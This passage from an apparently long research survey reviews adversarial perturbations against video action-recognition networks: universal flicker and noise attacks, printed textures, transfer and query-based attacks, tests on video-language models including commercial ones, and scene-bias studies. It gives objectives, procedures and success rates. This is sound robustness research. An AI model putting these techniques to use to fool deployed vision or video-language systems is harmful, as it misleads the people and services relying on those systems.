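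They also tested how much of the effect comes from the computed sequence and how much from flicker as such. For each cap on the size of an offset, they computed a universal perturbation and then shuffled its values across frames and colours. On I3D, the results were:

| Largest offset allowed | Computed flicker | Same values, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 22.9% |
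| 15% | 78.1% | 29.3% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 42.0% |

The computed sequence fooled at least twice as many videos as shuffled versions did at every cap, so the arrangement matters. But at the highest cap, even a shuffled flicker changed the label of 42% of videos. That cap is 51 on the scale from 0 to 255, more than six times the cap of 8 common in other attacks, and the headline figure of 93.0% depends on it. At the same cap, the attack also fooled three other 3D convolutional networks on 77.1% to 90.3% of videos, even though these networks take only 16 frames and so leave the attacker just 48 numbers to set.

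Because the offset is the same across the whole frame, changes in lighting can imitate it. Pony and colleagues did this with a colour-changing LED lamp in a room with a camera. While the lamp ran a sequence computed for a similar scene, I3D labelled a person who was ironing as "drawing". The correct label returned shortly after the lamp stopped, once the network's 90-frame window no longer contained the flicker. They also demonstrated a universal version, which was plainly visible to people. They showed examples but gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the effect can work through a lamp and a camera, but not how often it does. A lamp that strongly lights a small room would also have far less effect in a sports hall or on an outdoor pitch.

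### Breaking one action and sparing the rest

An attacker who wants to hide one action also wants the other actions to keep their correct labels, because absurd labels would reveal the attack. Li and colleagues first tried an ordinary universal perturbation on a C3D network trained on UCF101. It made the network misclassify 84.0% of the clips of people applying lipstick, the class they wanted to hide, but it also reduced accuracy on the other 100 classes from 91.8% to 45.2%. For example, the network labeled archery as "swing" and biking as "golf swing".

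They then designed a "dual-purpose" perturbation that minimises

λ Σ −log(1 − Q(x + δ)) + Σ −log Q(x + δ)

The first sum runs over clips of the target class and the second over all the others. Q is again the probability of the correct label. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy, so the attacker is trying to make the network misclassify the target class while helping it classify everything else correctly. A larger λ puts more weight on misclassifying the target class. Li and colleagues train a second network, the generator, instead of adjusting δ directly. The generator learns to turn random numbers into a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than 10, while C3D stays fixed.

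When the perturbation lined up with the network's clips, C3D misclassified 84.5% of the lipstick clips and still labelled 88.0% of the other clips correctly. But averaged over all 16 possible starting positions, the misclassification rate for lipstick clips fell to 68.3%. In one example, the perturbation changed "apply lipstick" to "apply eye makeup" at only four of the 16 positions. Training the generator on shifted copies of the perturbation produced a "circular" version that worked at all 16 positions in that example and made C3D misclassify 84% of lipstick clips on average.

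Li and colleagues also tried a simpler design that repeats one pattern on every frame and so has no timing to get wrong. They tested both designs on UCF101 and on two hand gestures from Jester. Each cell gives the share of target clips misclassified, followed by the share of other clips still labelled correctly:

| Target class | No perturbation | Circular | Same pattern on every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
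| Applying lipstick (UCF101) | 4.5% / 91.8% | 84.0% / 87.5% | 87.6% / 83.4% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 12.9% / 90.4% | 85.1% / 81.0% | 84.6% / 80.0% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | 6.3% / 89.9% | 79.0% / unclear | 70.9% / 54.8% |

Li and colleagues give 57.78% for two different quantities, so that figure is unclear. They also swap the two circular results for lipstick in one passage, so the table follows their fuller account.

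The class hardly seemed to matter in the flickering attack, but the lipstick attack made the network misclassify one class while lowering accuracy on the other 100 by only about four percentage points. This dual-purpose perturbation was also as strong against lipstick as the ordinary universal one. A network evidently has some weaknesses that many actions share and others that affect mainly one action, and the objective determines which kind the attacker finds. A perturbation with shapes in it can exploit the second kind, but a uniform flicker probably can't.

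Some classes are easier than others to attack without affecting the rest. Li and colleagues point out that "sliding hand right" closely resembles "sliding two fingers right", so the attacker doesn't have to disturb the movement much to get a wrong label. "Shaking hand" has no such similar class, and there the attack succeeded less often and affected other gestures more. By the same reasoning, a basketball shot might be easier to attack selectively than a sport that resembles nothing else in the dataset. Li and colleagues mention similar results for other UCF101 targets but give no figures for a sport.

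The two datasets also led to different perturbations. On UCF101, the 16 frames of the circular perturbation looked much alike, and repeating one pattern worked about as well. On Jester, the frames changed more over time, and the repeated pattern was clearly weaker for "shaking hand". Universal perturbations can evidently work on many actions in quite different ways, since one for UCF101 may not need to change over time at all, while the flickering attack consists only of change over time.

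### U3D: universal noise with a handful of settings

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of choices still further in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*. Their attack, U3D, uses two kinds of noise that create natural-looking textures in computer graphics. The noise extends through time as well as across the picture, so it changes smoothly from frame to frame.

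The Perlin noise version has five settings. Three set the wavelengths in the horizontal, vertical and time directions, one sets the number of layers of detail, and one controls a sine function that turns the noise into pixel changes. The Gabor noise version has three settings, for the strength, width and frequency of a small wave pattern that the attack repeats at random points. In both versions, a formula produces the whole perturbation from the settings the attacker chooses.

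Xie and colleagues look for settings that push the network's internal features for the perturbed clip as far as possible from its features for the original clip, an objective that doesn't use labels. They add up this distance over the network's layers and average it over training videos and time shifts. They search for the best settings with particle swarm optimisation, which tries many combinations at once and gradually moves them towards the best found so far.

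They chose the settings using C3D and 500 videos from HMDB51, a dataset of 51 actions that include fencing and golf. They then added the noise to the whole of UCF101, with no pixel value changing by more than 8:

| Perturbation | Success rate on C3D, UCF101 |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 5.3% |
| U3D noise with random settings | 43.2% |
| U3D, Perlin noise | 82.6% |
| U3D, Gabor noise | 85.4% |

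Five numbers, or three, can't hold much information about any particular action, and the transfer between datasets supports this. When Xie and colleagues chose the Perlin settings using some of the videos in UCF101, the success rate on the rest was 88.4%. When they chose the settings using UCF Crime, a collection of surveillance videos of accidents, explosions, shootings and other incidents, the success rate on UCF101 was still 82.4%, even though UCF Crime contains almost none of the relevant actions.

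As with the shuffled flicker, a good part of the effect doesn't depend on the optimisation. Smooth noise with random settings was about half as successful as the optimised version. But uniform noise of the same maximum size did almost nothing, so the network seems to be particularly sensitive to smooth, large-scale patterns.

A universal perturbation can also be hard to notice. Xie and colleagues asked students to compare original videos with versions perturbed by U3D, and the students reported a difference in 3.6% of 386 pairs. They also reported a difference in about 2% of pairs of identical videos. The same students noticed the circular perturbation by Li and colleagues in 85.4% of pairs, although its limit of 10 per pixel value is only slightly higher than U3D's.

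### Extra frames and still images

An attacker can add frames to a video and leave the original footage unchanged. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added a few dummy frames, such as a "thanks for watching" screen, to each video and perturbed only those frames. They argue that adding the same frames to every video already moves each one closer to the boundary between one label and another, so the perturbation doesn't have to move it as far.

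Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, computed their perturbation using only still images and an image classifier. Because an image classifier can't process time, they chose the perturbation to make the features of neighbouring frames as dissimilar as possible. The method works for videos of different lengths and doesn't depend on where a clip begins. Their success with still images is further evidence that a universal video perturbation need not contain anything specific to an action.

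### A printed texture

The perturbations described so far cover entire frames. TARA, the attack in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, is limited to a small printed texture on an object's surface. The texture stays the same, but its position, size and angle in the frame change as the object and camera move, and a hand may cover part of it. The texture replaces the pixels behind it instead of being added to them, so there is no budget ε and viewers can see it.

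A single texture has to work across all these variations and across different videos. When the researchers optimised it directly, the gradients from different videos often conflicted, and a step that helped with one video did little for the others. TARA therefore works in two stages. The first ignores labels and chooses a texture that makes the network's internal representations of different attacked videos more alike, and less like those of the original videos. The second adjusts the texture to cause wrong predictions, giving more weight to videos in which little of it is visible.

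The researchers optimised a separate texture for each network, with full access to its parameters. On Something-Something V2, they used 184 clips to compute the textures and 144 others to test them. They also adapted several earlier methods to the same task, including the one by Kim and colleagues:

| Texture | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE | InternVideo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
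| Plain black | 5.6% | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 5.6% | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| TARA | 34.7% | 17.7% | 25.7% |

These fooling rates are far below those of the digital attacks, as expected for a small object in a moving scene. The black texture is a control for the effect of covering part of the picture, which accounts for more than half of TARA's success on VideoMAE. The method by Kim and colleagues was probably at a disadvantage because it relies on differences between neighbouring frames, and a printed pattern can't change between frames.

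TARA did better on first-person videos of people cooking, where the networks had to predict the next action. Its average fooling rate on unseen clips was 41.1% across three networks, and 67.1% on V-JEPA 2.1, the most vulnerable. Without the first stage, the average fell to 36.4%, so conflicts between videos make a shared texture harder to find but not impossible. Ignoring the texture's movement cut the average to 6.6%.

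The researchers also printed textures, attached them to real objects and filmed the results. V-JEPA 2 then misclassified 28.2% of the actions it had previously recognised, and wrongly predicted 32.1% of the next actions it had previously predicted correctly. Textures inserted digitally into the same scenes gave similar figures. None of these tests used sports footage, in which objects usually move faster and the camera is farther away. Blur weakened the texture in simulations, so fast motion might well weaken it too.

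### Why one pattern can work on so many clips

Most attempts to explain universal perturbations come from research on photographs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) examined the smallest change to each photograph that made a network label it differently. Many of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions instead of being scattered across the space of possible changes. A random perturbation built from 100 of these directions fooled the network on about 38% of new photographs, compared with about 10% for an unrestricted random perturbation of the same length.

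The U3D results look similar. Smooth noise with random settings was about eight times as successful as uniform noise, possibly because smooth patterns lie along directions that many videos share. This is a guess based on the outcome, since none of these video studies measured those directions. The conflicting gradients in TARA indicate that any such sharing is partial.

Another explanation is that the network responds to the perturbation as an input in its own right. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared a network's output for a perturbed photograph with its outputs for the photograph alone and for the perturbation alone. With a universal perturbation, the combined output was much more similar to the output for the perturbation. In effect, the network classifies the perturbation, and the photograph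 acts as noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had also noticed that their universal perturbations made networks assign the same few "dominant" labels to many different photographs.

If this happens in video, a basketball clip and a tennis clip with the same perturbation should often receive the same wrong label. The few examples from Li and colleagues don't fit this prediction, because archery became "swing", biking became "golf swing" and a crawling baby became "cutting in kitchen". Three examples are too few to settle the question, and fooling rates can't settle it either, because they count every wrong label alike. Counting how often each wrong label appears would be a good test. U3D does show that an attacker doesn't have to aim for a dominant class, because its objective only pushes features away from their original values.

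Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that targeted universal perturbations for photographs have two properties that perturbations made for a single image lack. Their effect is concentrated in small regions that people also find meaningful, and they still work after being moved to another part of the picture.

Neither property carries over neatly to video. A flicker has no regions at all, yet it fooled I3D on 93.0% of videos. Tolerance of movement across the picture also doesn't seem to guarantee tolerance of shifts in time. The dual-purpose perturbation lost 16 percentage points when its timing was off, until Li and colleagues trained it on shifted copies. The idea of shared directions currently fits the video results best, mainly because it assumes little about what the pattern looks like.

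### What the results say about sports

None of these video studies reports how well one perturbation works on individual sports such as tennis, diving and basketball. Pony and colleagues give an average and a standard deviation across their 100 classes, and each class had its own perturbation. Li and colleagues give detailed results only for applying lipstick and two hand gestures. Xie and colleagues report success rates for whole datasets, and the TARA experiments used no sports dataset.

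The overall figures still set a lower limit on the success rate for sports videos. U3D with Gabor noise succeeded on 85.4% of UCF101 and failed on 14.6%. Sports make up about half of the classes. Assuming they also make up about half of the videos, the perturbation worked on about 71% of sports videos in the worst case, where every failure was a sports video. The same calculation gives about 65% for the Perlin version.

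So a single perturbation must have worked on most of the sports videos in UCF101, though not necessarily on most videos of each sport. A perturbation that fooled the network on every diving video but only half of the basketball videos could produce the same total as one that worked equally well on both.

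## Perturbations that carry over to other models

An attacker needs access to the target network to compute most of the perturbations described so far. Without it, they can use a similar open network.

### The surrogate procedure

The open network is the surrogate, f, and the system under attack is the target, g:

1. Choose a surrogate that does a similar job to the target, such as an open Kinetics-400 classifier.
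2. Run a white-box attack, such as I-FGSM, on the surrogate.
3. Add the resulting perturbation to the clip and give the clip to the target.

The attacker doesn't need g's gradients or even its outputs. Researchers measure the fooling rate on g, usually with clips that every network in the experiment labelled correctly before the attack.

A perturbation computed on f raises g's loss only to the extent that the gradients of f and g agree. Suppose the gradients have the same sign at a fraction p of the pixel values, and g is equally sensitive to every value. An FGSM perturbation computed on f then shifts g's score by 2p − 1 times as much as a direct attack on g. At 50% agreement the contributions cancel and the perturbation has no more effect than random noise, while at 60% it has a fifth of the full effect.

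In the earlier linear example, a budget of 8/255 shifted the score by 1.51, and the gap between "basketball" and "tennis swing" was 1.23. A budget of 16/255, which is common in transfer studies, doubles the shift to 3.02. f and g would then have to agree on the sign at about 70% of the values to close the gap. Real networks aren't linear, so this only illustrates why transfer is difficult and why attackers use larger budgets for it.

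Taking more steps of I-FGSM can make the perturbation less effective against g. Each step fits the perturbation more closely to f, so it overfits to quirks that g doesn't share.

### Temporal translation

In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that ten-step attacks on video generally transferred worse than one-step attacks, although on photographs the improved multi-step attacks transfer better. (This is a different team from Wei, Zhu and Su, who devised the sparse attack.)

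They suspected the cause was that two networks may recognise the same action from different moments, for example one from the jump and the other from the release of the ball. A perturbation fitted to f would then have most of its effect in frames that matter little to g.

To check this, they measured how much each frame mattered to six networks, using 400 Kinetics clips. One measure was the rise in the loss after they blanked out the frame, and another was the rise after they replaced it with the average of its two neighbours. A third used Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of the input that support the label. They ranked the frames of each clip by importance and compared the rankings from each pair of networks with Spearman's coefficient:

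ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (T(T² − 1))

T is the number of frames, and d is the difference between a frame's ranks in the two networks. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. The correlations between different networks were low on all three measures.

Their attack, temporal translation, therefore averages over different positions in time:

1. Shift the perturbed clip by every number of frames up to L, forwards and backwards. Frames that drop off one end return at the other.
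2. Compute f's gradient for the original and all the shifted copies, 2L + 1 gradients in total.
3. Shift each gradient back, so that its frames line up with those of the original clip.
4. Average the gradients, giving more weight to small shifts.
5. Take an FGSM or I-FGSM step using this average.

With the roll function from the universal attacks, the combined gradient is

G = Σ ω_τ roll(∇J(f(roll(x + δ, τ)), y), −τ), for τ from −L to L

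The weights ω_τ add up to 1, and Wei and colleagues took them from a bell curve. They set L to 7, so each step needs 15 gradients instead of one. The perturbation moves with the clip, so it stays on the same frames, unlike in the universal attacks.

The experiments used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and three kinds of network: SlowFast, NL and TPN. NL adds layers to I3D that compare distant parts of the clip, and TPN combines features from several depths to handle both fast and slow actions. Each kind had a 50-layer and a 101-layer version, and the 101-layer versions served as surrogates. On average, temporal translation fooled the other networks on 61.56% of Kinetics-400 clips and 48.60% of UCF101 clips.

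With NL or SlowFast as the surrogate, the ten-step version beat plain I-FGSM by more than 30 percentage points on every target. The gains were small with TPN as the surrogate; for example, the one-step version beat FGSM by less than one point against the larger SlowFast. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that TPN depends less on particular moments.

Temporal translation also improved other transfer methods. The table gives average fooling rates for all three surrogates:

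| Method | UCF101, alone | UCF101, with temporal translation | Kinetics, alone | Kinetics, with temporal translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the picture sideways, 1 step | 46.0% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 63.2% |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 33.6% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 63.5% |
| Disturbing the attention map, 10 steps | 10.0% | 12.9% | 8.5% | 10.6% |

With momentum, each step also uses the gradients from earlier steps. The attention method works well only if the surrogate and target rely on similar parts of the clip, so its poor results fit the explanation that they rely on different parts.

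With NL as surrogate, the ten-step attack fooled the targets on 43.4% of clips with small shifts, 26.8% with shifts of about half a clip, and 23.3% with frames in random positions. If shifting helped only by stopping the perturbation from depending on f's preferred moments, large or random shifts should have worked at least as well as small ones. Wei and colleagues attribute the advantage of small shifts to steadier gradients. Part of the benefit may therefore come from averaging several similar gradients, which removes quirks of f, including those unrelated to time.

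The averages also include networks closely related to the surrogate. Perturbations made on the 101-layer NL network fooled the 50-layer version at a high rate whatever the shift length, so attacks on unrelated networks should succeed at a lower rate than average.

### From photographs to video

If a close fit to one network's use of time is the problem, an attacker could leave time out altogether. In a second study, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, computed perturbations using only image classifiers that had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each frame xᵢ, the attack minimises

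cos(φ(xᵢ + δ), φ(xᵢ)), subject to the usual budget

Here φ is the output of a middle layer of the image classifier, a long list of numbers called features. The cosine is 1 when the perturbed and original features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack needs no label for the frame. It takes 60 steps per frame and then reassembles the frames into a video.

A classifier's last layer computes each class score by multiplying the features by that class's weights. For a correctly labelled input, the features and the weights of the correct class point in roughly the same direction, so turning the features by a right angle should lower the score sharply. This reasoning can't fully explain the attack's success, because it applies to the features just before the last layer and the attack worked best on middle layers.

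In one example, a video of someone catching or throwing a baseball became "abseiling". These are the fooling rates at a budget of 16/255, averaged over the same six types of video network:

| Surrogate | Kinetics-400 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 54.3% | 38.6% |
| VGG-16 | 55.3% | 35.8% |
| AlexNet | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| All four together | 77.9% | 65.7% |

An older method that makes the features vary less reached only 41.4% on Kinetics with ResNet-101. Using all four image networks together also beat most attacks that used a video network as the surrogate, even when those attacks had extra tuning. The exception was TPN on Kinetics. Wei and colleagues suggest that TPN captures motion better and that motion matters more in Kinetics than in UCF101, but this is a guess.

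The obvious explanation is that image and video networks compute similar features, such as edges, textures and shapes, so a perturbation that damages them in one kind of network also damages them in the other. Wei and colleagues found positive cosines between the features of the two kinds, but this is weak evidence. Features of this type are rarely negative, so even unrelated sets tend to have a positive cosine, and the researchers had chosen the layers with the highest similarity. The fooling rates are more convincing, because a perturbation made without any information about motion changed the label of three in four Kinetics clips.

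### Targets built from a public network

Many developers build a video network by adapting a large pretrained network, often a public one. An attacker who can guess which network they started from has an unusually good surrogate, even without knowing what the target model does.

*From Pretrain to Pain* exploits this with TVA, the attack that left the action detector AdaTAD almost useless. TVA uses no labels, only the features of the public network. It perturbs the video to increase the sum of three terms. The first is the distance between the perturbed and original features. The second pushes each perturbed frame's features away from that frame's original features and towards those of other frames. The third makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike, an idea also used in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*.

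The middle term contributes most. With I-FGSM and the distance term alone, the average score of four detectors fell to 10.98%. Adding the term for neighbouring frames lowered it to 9.90%, while adding the middle term instead lowered it to 4.00%. Using all three terms gave 3.32%.

How much of the public network the target keeps also matters. AdaTAD fine-tunes VideoMAE, which means that training continues and changes its weights. ActionFormer, TriDet and DyFaDet leave the pretrained network frozen and train only the parts that come after it:

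| Attack on VideoMAE-Base, budget 8/255 | ActionFormer | TriDet | DyFaDet | AdaTAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 6.7% | 6.8% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| TVA with momentum | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 4.1% |

Even the ordinary attack caused most of the performance loss. When the network is frozen, the attacker effectively has a copy of the part that processes the pixels, so the attack is close to white-box. Fine-tuning made AdaTAD somewhat more resistant, but far from enough to protect it.

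*From Pretrain to Pain* explains the difference with the chain rule. The gradient of a deep network is a product with one factor per block of layers. Fine-tuning changes every factor slightly, and the changes multiply. If a network has 12 blocks and each factor grows by 5%, the product grows by about 80%. Real changes differ in direction as well as size, so the surrogate's gradient gradually stops matching the target's.

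The scores above are for THUMOS14, where the detectors find sports actions such as diving or a javelin throw in long videos. These scores are among the few results here that come from sports alone, but they don't measure transfer between sports.

### Video-language models

A video-language model combines an encoder, which turns the video into features, with a language model that answers questions about it. Developers often use a public encoder here too. *From Pretrain to Pain* attacked three such encoders and counted how many correct answers about actions became wrong:

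| Encoder attacked | Model tested | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | VideoLLaVA | 46.9% | 6.3% | 71.9% |
| QFormer | VideoChat2 | 58.9% | 66.1% | 57.1% |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | 38.0% | 67.6% | 76.1% |

TVA did best on two of the three models. The momentum attack's success rate ranged from 6.3% to 67.6% across models, so a method's success against one model does little to predict its success against another.

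Perturbations computed on SigLIP also worked on two commercial models whose weights aren't public. At 16/255, twice the usual budget, they succeeded on 48.8% of action-recognition questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% with GPT-5 mini. These rates come from at most 100 videos. There is no comparison with random noise of the same strength, so some of the answers might have changed anyway.

For the *VMDT* benchmark, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 1,523 test items by attacking surrogate models, then gave them to 19 models that answer questions about video. The tasks included action recognition, but counting and judging positions were the hardest. All kinds of models were vulnerable, though larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

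Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, ranked 23 models using transferred perturbations on selected key frames. The two families with both a small and a large version support the finding about size:

| Family | Rank of 7B version | Rank of 72B version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 22 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 19 | 14 |

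"7B" means seven billion parameters. Across model families, however, size was a poor predictor of rank, since models of about this size took the top four places. Commercial models had no clear advantage either. Gemini 1.5 Flash came sixth, Claude Sonnet 4 twelfth and GPT-4o eighteenth. A rank doesn't show how many answers the attack changed, and a model might rank low because it was less accurate before the attack. All these models are at least a year old, so the rankings are a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

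### FeatureFool

The attacks above all adjust the perturbation step by step. Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureFool*, skip this entirely and take a ready-made pattern from a different video:

1. Take any other video and use optical flow to find the frame with the most movement.
2. Run C3D or I3D on that video and trace the score of its class back to the pixels of the chosen frame. Tang and colleagues discard negative values on the way back, which leaves a sharp map of the outlines that support the label.
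3. Scale the map down and add it to every frame of the clip under attack.

This involves a kind of transfer between videos as well as between models. Choosing the other video at random gave about the same fooling rate, roughly 70%, as choosing the one most similar to the clip under attack, so the pattern evidently doesn't have to match the action it covers.

Tang and colleagues describe FeatureFool as a black-box attack that needs no queries, and report fooling rates of 70% to 74% on UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics-400. But in those tests, the network that produced the map used in the attack was also the target. When C3D produced the map and I3D was the target, or the reverse, the rates were 64% to 68%, which is still high for such a simple method.

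The perturbation isn't especially small. Tang and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.6 to 30.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 to 9.5 in pixel values that range from 0 to 255. An attack that changed every pixel value by the full budget of 8 would have a ratio of about 30.1 decibels.

It's also unclear how much the map contributes. Using a random frame instead of the one with the most movement lowered the fooling rate on C3D from 70% to 53%, so the pattern's content matters. But Tang and colleagues' main tests don't include a random pattern of the same strength, and in the U3D experiments, smooth noise with random settings fooled C3D on 43.2% of UCF101 videos. Any strong, structured pattern added to the clip might achieve a good part of FeatureFool's success.

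### Asking the target directly

When transfer fails, an attacker can instead query the target model with altered clips and learn from its outputs. With enough queries, the attacker can estimate the gradient by adding small random changes and recording which ones raise the loss. Treating each value separately would take a huge number of queries for a clip with millions of pixel values, so attackers look for ways to reduce the number of values they have to choose.

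V-BAD, a 2019 method, starts with a rough perturbation transferred from image models. According to Wei and colleagues, it then divides this perturbation into parts and uses queries to estimate a correction for each part. A later attack uses motion to decide which pixels to change together.

Tang and colleagues compared FeatureFool with four query-based methods on C3D and I3D. The ranges cover both networks and all three datasets:

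| Attack | Average queries per video | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS, patches placed by random search | 1 | 52% to 62% |
| Adv-watermark, a transparent watermark | 346 to 769 | 49% to 61% |
| BSC, comments running across the screen | 3,017 to 5,103 | 70% to 76% |
| PatchAttack, coloured patches placed by reinforcement learning | 4,625 to 6,524 | 52% to 71% |
| FeatureFool, map from the target network | 0 | 70% to 74% |

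PatchAttack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and favours those that bring a reward, here a wrong label. It needed the most queries but was not the most successful. All four query-based attacks changed the video much more visibly than FeatureFool.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since FeatureFool used the target's weights and the others used only its outputs. Unlike plain transfer, queries let the attacker see whether the attack has worked and keep trying. But thousands of near-identical uploads would be expensive on a commercial service and easy to notice.

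### Why perturbations transfer

Shared features can be enough for a perturbation to carry over from one model to another, even if the models learned different labels. The image-to-video attack used the features of image classifiers trained to label photographs, and didn't use those labels. TVA likewise used only VideoMAE's features. Both attacks still caused errors in systems that recognise actions. Shared labels may also help, perhaps because networks that learn the same labels draw similar boundaries between them, so a perturbation that moves a clip across one network's boundary often moves it across the other's.

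Those shared features could come from common pretraining. Consistent with this, the VideoMAE-based detectors that kept its weights unchanged were most affected, but the experiment included no detector built on an unrelated network. The image-to-video attack partly fills this gap, because Wei and colleagues trained their video networks from scratch on Kinetics-400 before adapting them to UCF101, so these networks shared no pretraining with the image classifiers. Fooling rates on Kinetics with ResNet-101 still ranged from 56% to 90%. Common pretraining therefore makes transfer easier but isn't required.

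Training on the same data doesn't seem to be required either, because ImageNet and Kinetics are separate collections. FeatureFool allows a more direct comparison, since Tang and colleagues changed the architecture and the training data separately:

| Network that produced the map | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Same as the target | 71.8% |
| Same architecture, different training dataset | 67.4% |
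| Different architecture, same training dataset | 65.8% |

The gap between the last two rows is too small to support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that architecture matters more than data. Each rate behind the averages comes from 100 videos and could easily be off by four or five points. I3D also starts from ImageNet weights, so two I3D networks trained on different action datasets still share that starting point. And all three datasets consist of ordinary videos of people, many of them playing sports, so their images aren't very different.

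The image-to-video results are better evidence that architecture matters. All four image classifiers were trained on ImageNet, but ResNet-101 was a far better surrogate than the other three, and all six targets were 3D versions of a ResNet. However, ResNet-101 is also much deeper than the other classifiers, and deeper networks may make better surrogates regardless of architecture.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to train networks from random weights in every combination of architecture and dataset, then repeat the training with a common pretrained start. They would also need many more than 100 clips for each pair of networks. One of the datasets should contain no sport, to show whether a surrogate must be trained on basketball or tennis before its perturbations can fool a network that recognises those sports.

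## Scene cues and what sports actions have in common

A perturbation that works on many sports must exploit something those sports share. Sports with different movements often have similar surroundings. Soccer and field hockey are both played on grass, and diving and water polo both need a pool. If a network relies on grass to recognise soccer and field hockey, a change that weakens its response to grass could make it mislabel both.

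This explanation holds only if networks rely on backgrounds and universal perturbations exploit that reliance. Researchers have tested the first claim many times, but there is much less evidence for the second.

### What the background gives away

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how well the scene alone predicts the action in UCF101. They took an image network that had learned to recognise types of place, such as a stadium or a kitchen, and left it unchanged. On top of its features they trained only a simple linear classifier to name the action. It chose the right label out of 101 for 59.7% of the videos, compared with 1.0% for guessing. Choi and colleagues express this as the dataset's scene representation bias:

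B = log(accuracy from scene features / accuracy from guessing)

For UCF101, B is log(59.7/1.0), or 4.09. If a dataset's backgrounds gave no information about the action, B would be 0. The place network's input also includes the people and their equipment, so a racket or a swimsuit may account for some of the 59.7%.

Diving48, a sports dataset, has far less of this bias. It has about 18,000 videos of 48 kinds of competitive dive, and all the scenes look alike. Its scene bias is 1.26. If that figure also uses the natural logarithm, scene features are about 3.5 times as accurate as guessing, or right roughly 7% of the time. A network has to tell the dives apart mainly by what the diver does, and the networks of 2019 did this badly. The network Choi and colleagues used reached 83.5% accuracy on UCF101 and 18.0% on Diving48. Part of that gap comes from the similarity of the actions themselves,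 because two dives are much more alike than UCF101 classes such as basketball and playing the cello.

Choi and colleagues then tried to make the network depend less on the scene. They trained it to recognise actions while preventing a second classifier from predicting the type of place from the network's features. They also covered the people in some videos with plain boxes and trained the network to be as unsure as possible about the action in those videos. The place classifier's accuracy dropped from 29.7% to 2.9%, still well above the 0.3% expected from guessing.

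| Dataset | Ordinary training | Less dependence on the scene |
|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| HMDB51 | 53.6% | 56.7% |
| Diving48 | 18.0% | 20.5% |

The relative gain was largest on Diving48, where the scene helps least. This suggests that ordinary training had led the network to learn scenes at the expense of movement.

### Replacing the background

When the background predicts the action, the network could use it as a cue, but it may not. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind the dual-purpose perturbation, tested this in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*. For their test set SCUBA, they cut the moving people out of each video and placed them on an unrelated still picture, which was a photograph of a place, a computer-generated painting or a pattern of wavy stripes. A companion set, SCUFO, repeats a single SCUBA frame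 to remove the movement too.

Their main comparison covers two networks, a convolutional one called TSM and a small video transformer called Swin-T:

| Dataset | TSM, original | TSM, SCUBA | Swin-T, original | Swin-T, SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 71.1% | 37.4% | 74.0% | 41.7% |
| HMDB51 | 70.4% | 38.0% | 73.9% | 43.9% |
| UCF101 | 94.6% | 25.6% | 96.2% | 42.3% |

The drop was steepest on UCF101, where half of the classes are sports. People shown the same videos recognised the action in 96% of those from UCF101 and 85% of those from Kinetics. But they had an easier task than the networks, since they only had to say whether the moving parts showed the action named in the question.

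Cutting people out also damages the video by leaving unnatural edges. The UCF101 masks outline only people, so a basketball hoop probably disappears along with the court. Two other results indicate that this damage isn't the whole explanation. One comes from ARAS, a set of real, unedited videos of actions in unusual places. TSM reached 57.9% accuracy on ARAS and Swin-T reached 60.2%, 13 to 14 percentage points below their accuracy on ordinary Kinetics videos, though the two sets may differ in other ways.

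The other result comes from StillMix, a training method from the same study. A helper network learns to predict the action from a single frame, and StillMix saves the frames that this network labels most confidently. During training, it blends these frames into other videos but keeps each video's own label, so still images become less useful for predicting the label. On UCF101, StillMix raised TSM's accuracy on SCUBA from 25.6% to 37.2% and Swin-T's from 42.3% to 58.2%, while accuracy on the original videos hardly changed. StillMix doesn't cut out and paste figures, so the networks had no practice with pasted figures. At least part of the original drop must therefore have come from reliance on still cues.

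Some of these cues are in the foreground. Li, Liu and colleagues also pasted a motionless person from another video into every frame, next to the moving one, which lowered Swin-T's accuracy on HMDB51 by about five more points. Clothing and equipment evidently matter as well, and helmets, rackets and team shirts each appear in several sports.

### Background reliance in newer models

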